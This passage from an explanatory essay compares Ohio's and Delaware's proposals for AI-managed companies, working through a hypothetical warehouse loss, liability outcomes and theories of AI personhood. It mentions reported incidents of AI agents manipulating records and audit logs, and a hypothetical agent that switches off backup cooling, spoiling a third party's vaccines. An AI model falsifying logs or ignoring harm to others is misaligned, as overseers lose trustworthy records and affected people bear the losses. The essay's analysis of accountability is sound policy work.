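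The signed activity logs are also weak evidence if the manager can falsify them. Fasken refers to recent incidents in which AI agents manipulated records and audit logs. Investigators would therefore need a second record that the manager could not alter.

TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Washington first intervened on 26 October 2026, when James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer. Comer wrote that he feared big AI companies and their backers would use AICs to avoid answering for reckless conduct. He also raised the possibility of regulatory capture, in which businesses shape rules to keep competitors out. Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the framework, and Delaware Public Media reports that the state paid it $10,000 for consulting in September. Comer asked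 for documents going back to January 2025, including internal AI chat logs, by 9 November. Meyer suggested that the letter had more to do with the coming election and said he would wait for "the political winds" to die down.

Comer may not be able to pursue the matter. Democrats won the House in November and take control on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), so he will lose the chair. Delaware's legislators also return in January, and WHYY reports that they are likely to consider the draft then. Nobody had introduced it as of 19 November.

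### A loss of $5 million

Suppose a storage firm called Northgate sets up a subsidiary to run a refrigerated warehouse and puts an AI agent in charge. The subsidiary has $1 million in cash and no debts. To save electricity, the agent switches off a backup cooling unit. The main unit then fails, and $5 million worth of a drug distributor's vaccines spoil.

Under the Ohio bill, the agent's appointment as manager was void, but the distributor can still bring a claim. The bill makes the owner or user of an AI liable, and its definition of "owner" includes any company that operates or controls the system. The subsidiary operated the agent, so it owes $5 million but can pay only $1 million.

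It is less clear whether Northgate owes the other $4 million. If it chose the agent and could change its instructions, it arguably exercised authority over it and is an owner too. But another section protects parent companies unless the claimant can "pierce the corporate veil", which means persuading a court to hold whoever is behind a company liable. The distributor would have to show that Northgate deliberately underfunded the subsidiary to avoid paying damages, used the corporate structure to hide or deflect liability, or controlled the AI directly while sheltering behind layers of companies. The bill also says that businesses may not use corporate protections to evade responsibility for direct harm, particularly if they were negligent. The distributor has good arguments, but it can't be sure of being paid in full.

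Under the Delaware draft, only the AIC owes the $5 million, and its $1 million goes to the distributor. Northgate, as the member, appears to lose only what it invested. The distributor could try the exceptions, arguing that storing vaccines was outside the AIC's stated purpose and Northgate knew about it, or that $1 million was never enough capital for a warehouse that held goods worth five times as much.

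The distributor could also rely on the member's duty to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, which the draft allows creditors to enforce. Suppose the Secretary of State has set the minimum at $500,000. Before the accident, the AIC had $1 million and no debts, so it passed that part of the test. Now it owes $5 million and would need assets of more than $5.5 million to pass again. Read literally, the draft obliges Northgate to put in over $4.5 million, which would leave the AIC with enough to pay the distributor in full.

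But Northgate would then be covering the AIC's debts, which the section on limited liability says a member need not do, even "by way of contribution". A court might decide that the duty to add capital applies only while the business is running. Northgate could also dissolve the AIC and argue that it owed creditors only what it had taken out after the dissolution. Since $4 million depends on how these sections interact, legislators would do well to clarify them before they vote.

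| Law and reading | Subsidiary pays | Northgate pays | Distributor absorbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, if only the subsidiary is liable | $1 million | Nothing | $4 million |
| Ohio, if the distributor can also reach Northgate | $1 million | $4 million | Nothing |
| Delaware, if limited liability holds | $1 million | Nothing beyond its investment | $4 million |
| Delaware, if an exception or the duty to add capital applies | $1 million | $4 million | Nothing |

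The same two outcomes are possible under both laws, and neither depends on whether the agent feels anything. An ordinary limited company with a human manager could leave the same shortfall. The distributor might then be able to sue the manager for her own negligence, but few managers could pay $4 million.

Limited liability also affects how carefully the warehouse is run. Say the backup unit costs $30,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of the accident by two percentage points. It prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × $5 million, or $100,000, so it is well worth having. But the subsidiary can lose only its $1 million, so the unit saves it only 0.02 × $1 million, or $20,000. An agent that perfectly protects the subsidiary's money will therefore switch the unit off. The capital works like the deposit that made the supplier's promise credible, and it also fails if it is too small. If Northgate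 had to pay for the whole loss, and the agent took Northgate's money into account, the unit would stay on. Compulsory insurance, which Fasken raises as a possibility, could do the same if the insurer charged more for a warehouse without a backup.

Both proposals also give Northgate some reason not to watch the AI too closely. In Ohio, a claimant can more easily hold the parent company liable if it directly controls the AI's decisions, though the owner's duty to supervise is a reason to watch closely. In Delaware, the presumption about what the agent knows applies to the agent and the AIC but not to the member, so a member that never reads the logs may be able to say truthfully that it knew nothing. The distributor could answer that Northgate should have known, since a member is allowed to see any record the AIC keeps.

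### Theories behind the two designs

Among theorists, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) come closest to Ohio's position in *The Rights Monster*. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of AI. They distinguish natural personhood, which humans have, from juristic personhood, which companies have. They argue that natural personhood requires consciousness and that the architecture of current neural networks makes them unlikely to be conscious. Even if these systems were conscious, Hoel and Aguirre think, they would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, and the way they operate in swarms makes the problem worse.

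Unlike the Ohio bill, this is an argument, and new evidence could change its conclusion. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, Hoel (2026) writes that it would be inappropriate to rule out AI personhood merely because AI is made of silicon.

A lack of consciousness can't be enough to disqualify an AI from juristic personhood, though, because companies aren't conscious and already have it. Opponents of AI-run companies need another reason, and Hoel and Aguirre offer the danger of losing control of AI. They want natural persons to stay in control, and they also call for registration and readable decisions. The danger of losing control would remain if the systems were conscious, and might be greater if they then had rights that made them harder to switch off.

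The demand for human control is stricter than Ohio's ban on AI managers if control means having the time, information and power to overrule the software. A manager with all three might have kept the backup unit running. But she would not have made the subsidiary better able to pay, so a rule about capital is still needed alongside one about control.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (October 2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues argue that consciousness is the wrong test for accountability. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and obligations that societies grant for practical purposes and can grant in part. An AI might, for example, be able to make contracts and pay damages but not vote. Maritime law has similarly long allowed claimants to sue a ship itself and have a court seize it, though nobody thinks ships are conscious.

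Delaware's draft fits this view well, since it gives the AIC only the powers it needs for business. But *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* reports a growing consensus that the reasons for considering AI personhood support the kind that belongs to beings with fundamental rights, not the kind that states create for companies. The draft's sponsors evidently disagree. Their reasons are commercial, and someone can accept them without thinking that an AI has any rights of its own.

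The difference matters when somebody wants to shut an AI down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) points out that states can dissolve the companies they create, so an AI with only corporate personhood poses no special legal problem, whereas an AI with natural personhood would. Under Delaware's draft, dissolving an AIC ends the company but not the software, so participants must also be able to terminate the agent. If the agent were conscious, terminating it could be a serious wrong, though dissolving the company would still be a legal formality.

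*How to Count AIs* (March 2026) begins with the problem that it is hard to tell which AI caused a harm when systems can be copied, merged and deleted. Its argument relies on property and incentives. If agents act through a company that owns assets, a claimant can sue the company without identifying the copy at fault, and whoever runs the company has a reason to protect what it owns. The company would still owe its debts if a developer retrained the agent.

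The incentive is less secure than the identity. Under Delaware's draft, the profits go to the member, and an agent that ruins the company loses nothing of its own. It will protect the company's assets only if its design leads it to. The warehouse agent did so when it turned off the cooling. Northgate chose that agent and could have told it to count the distributor's losses as well. Northgate has most reason to do that if it expects to pay for those losses, but neither proposal guarantees that it will have to.
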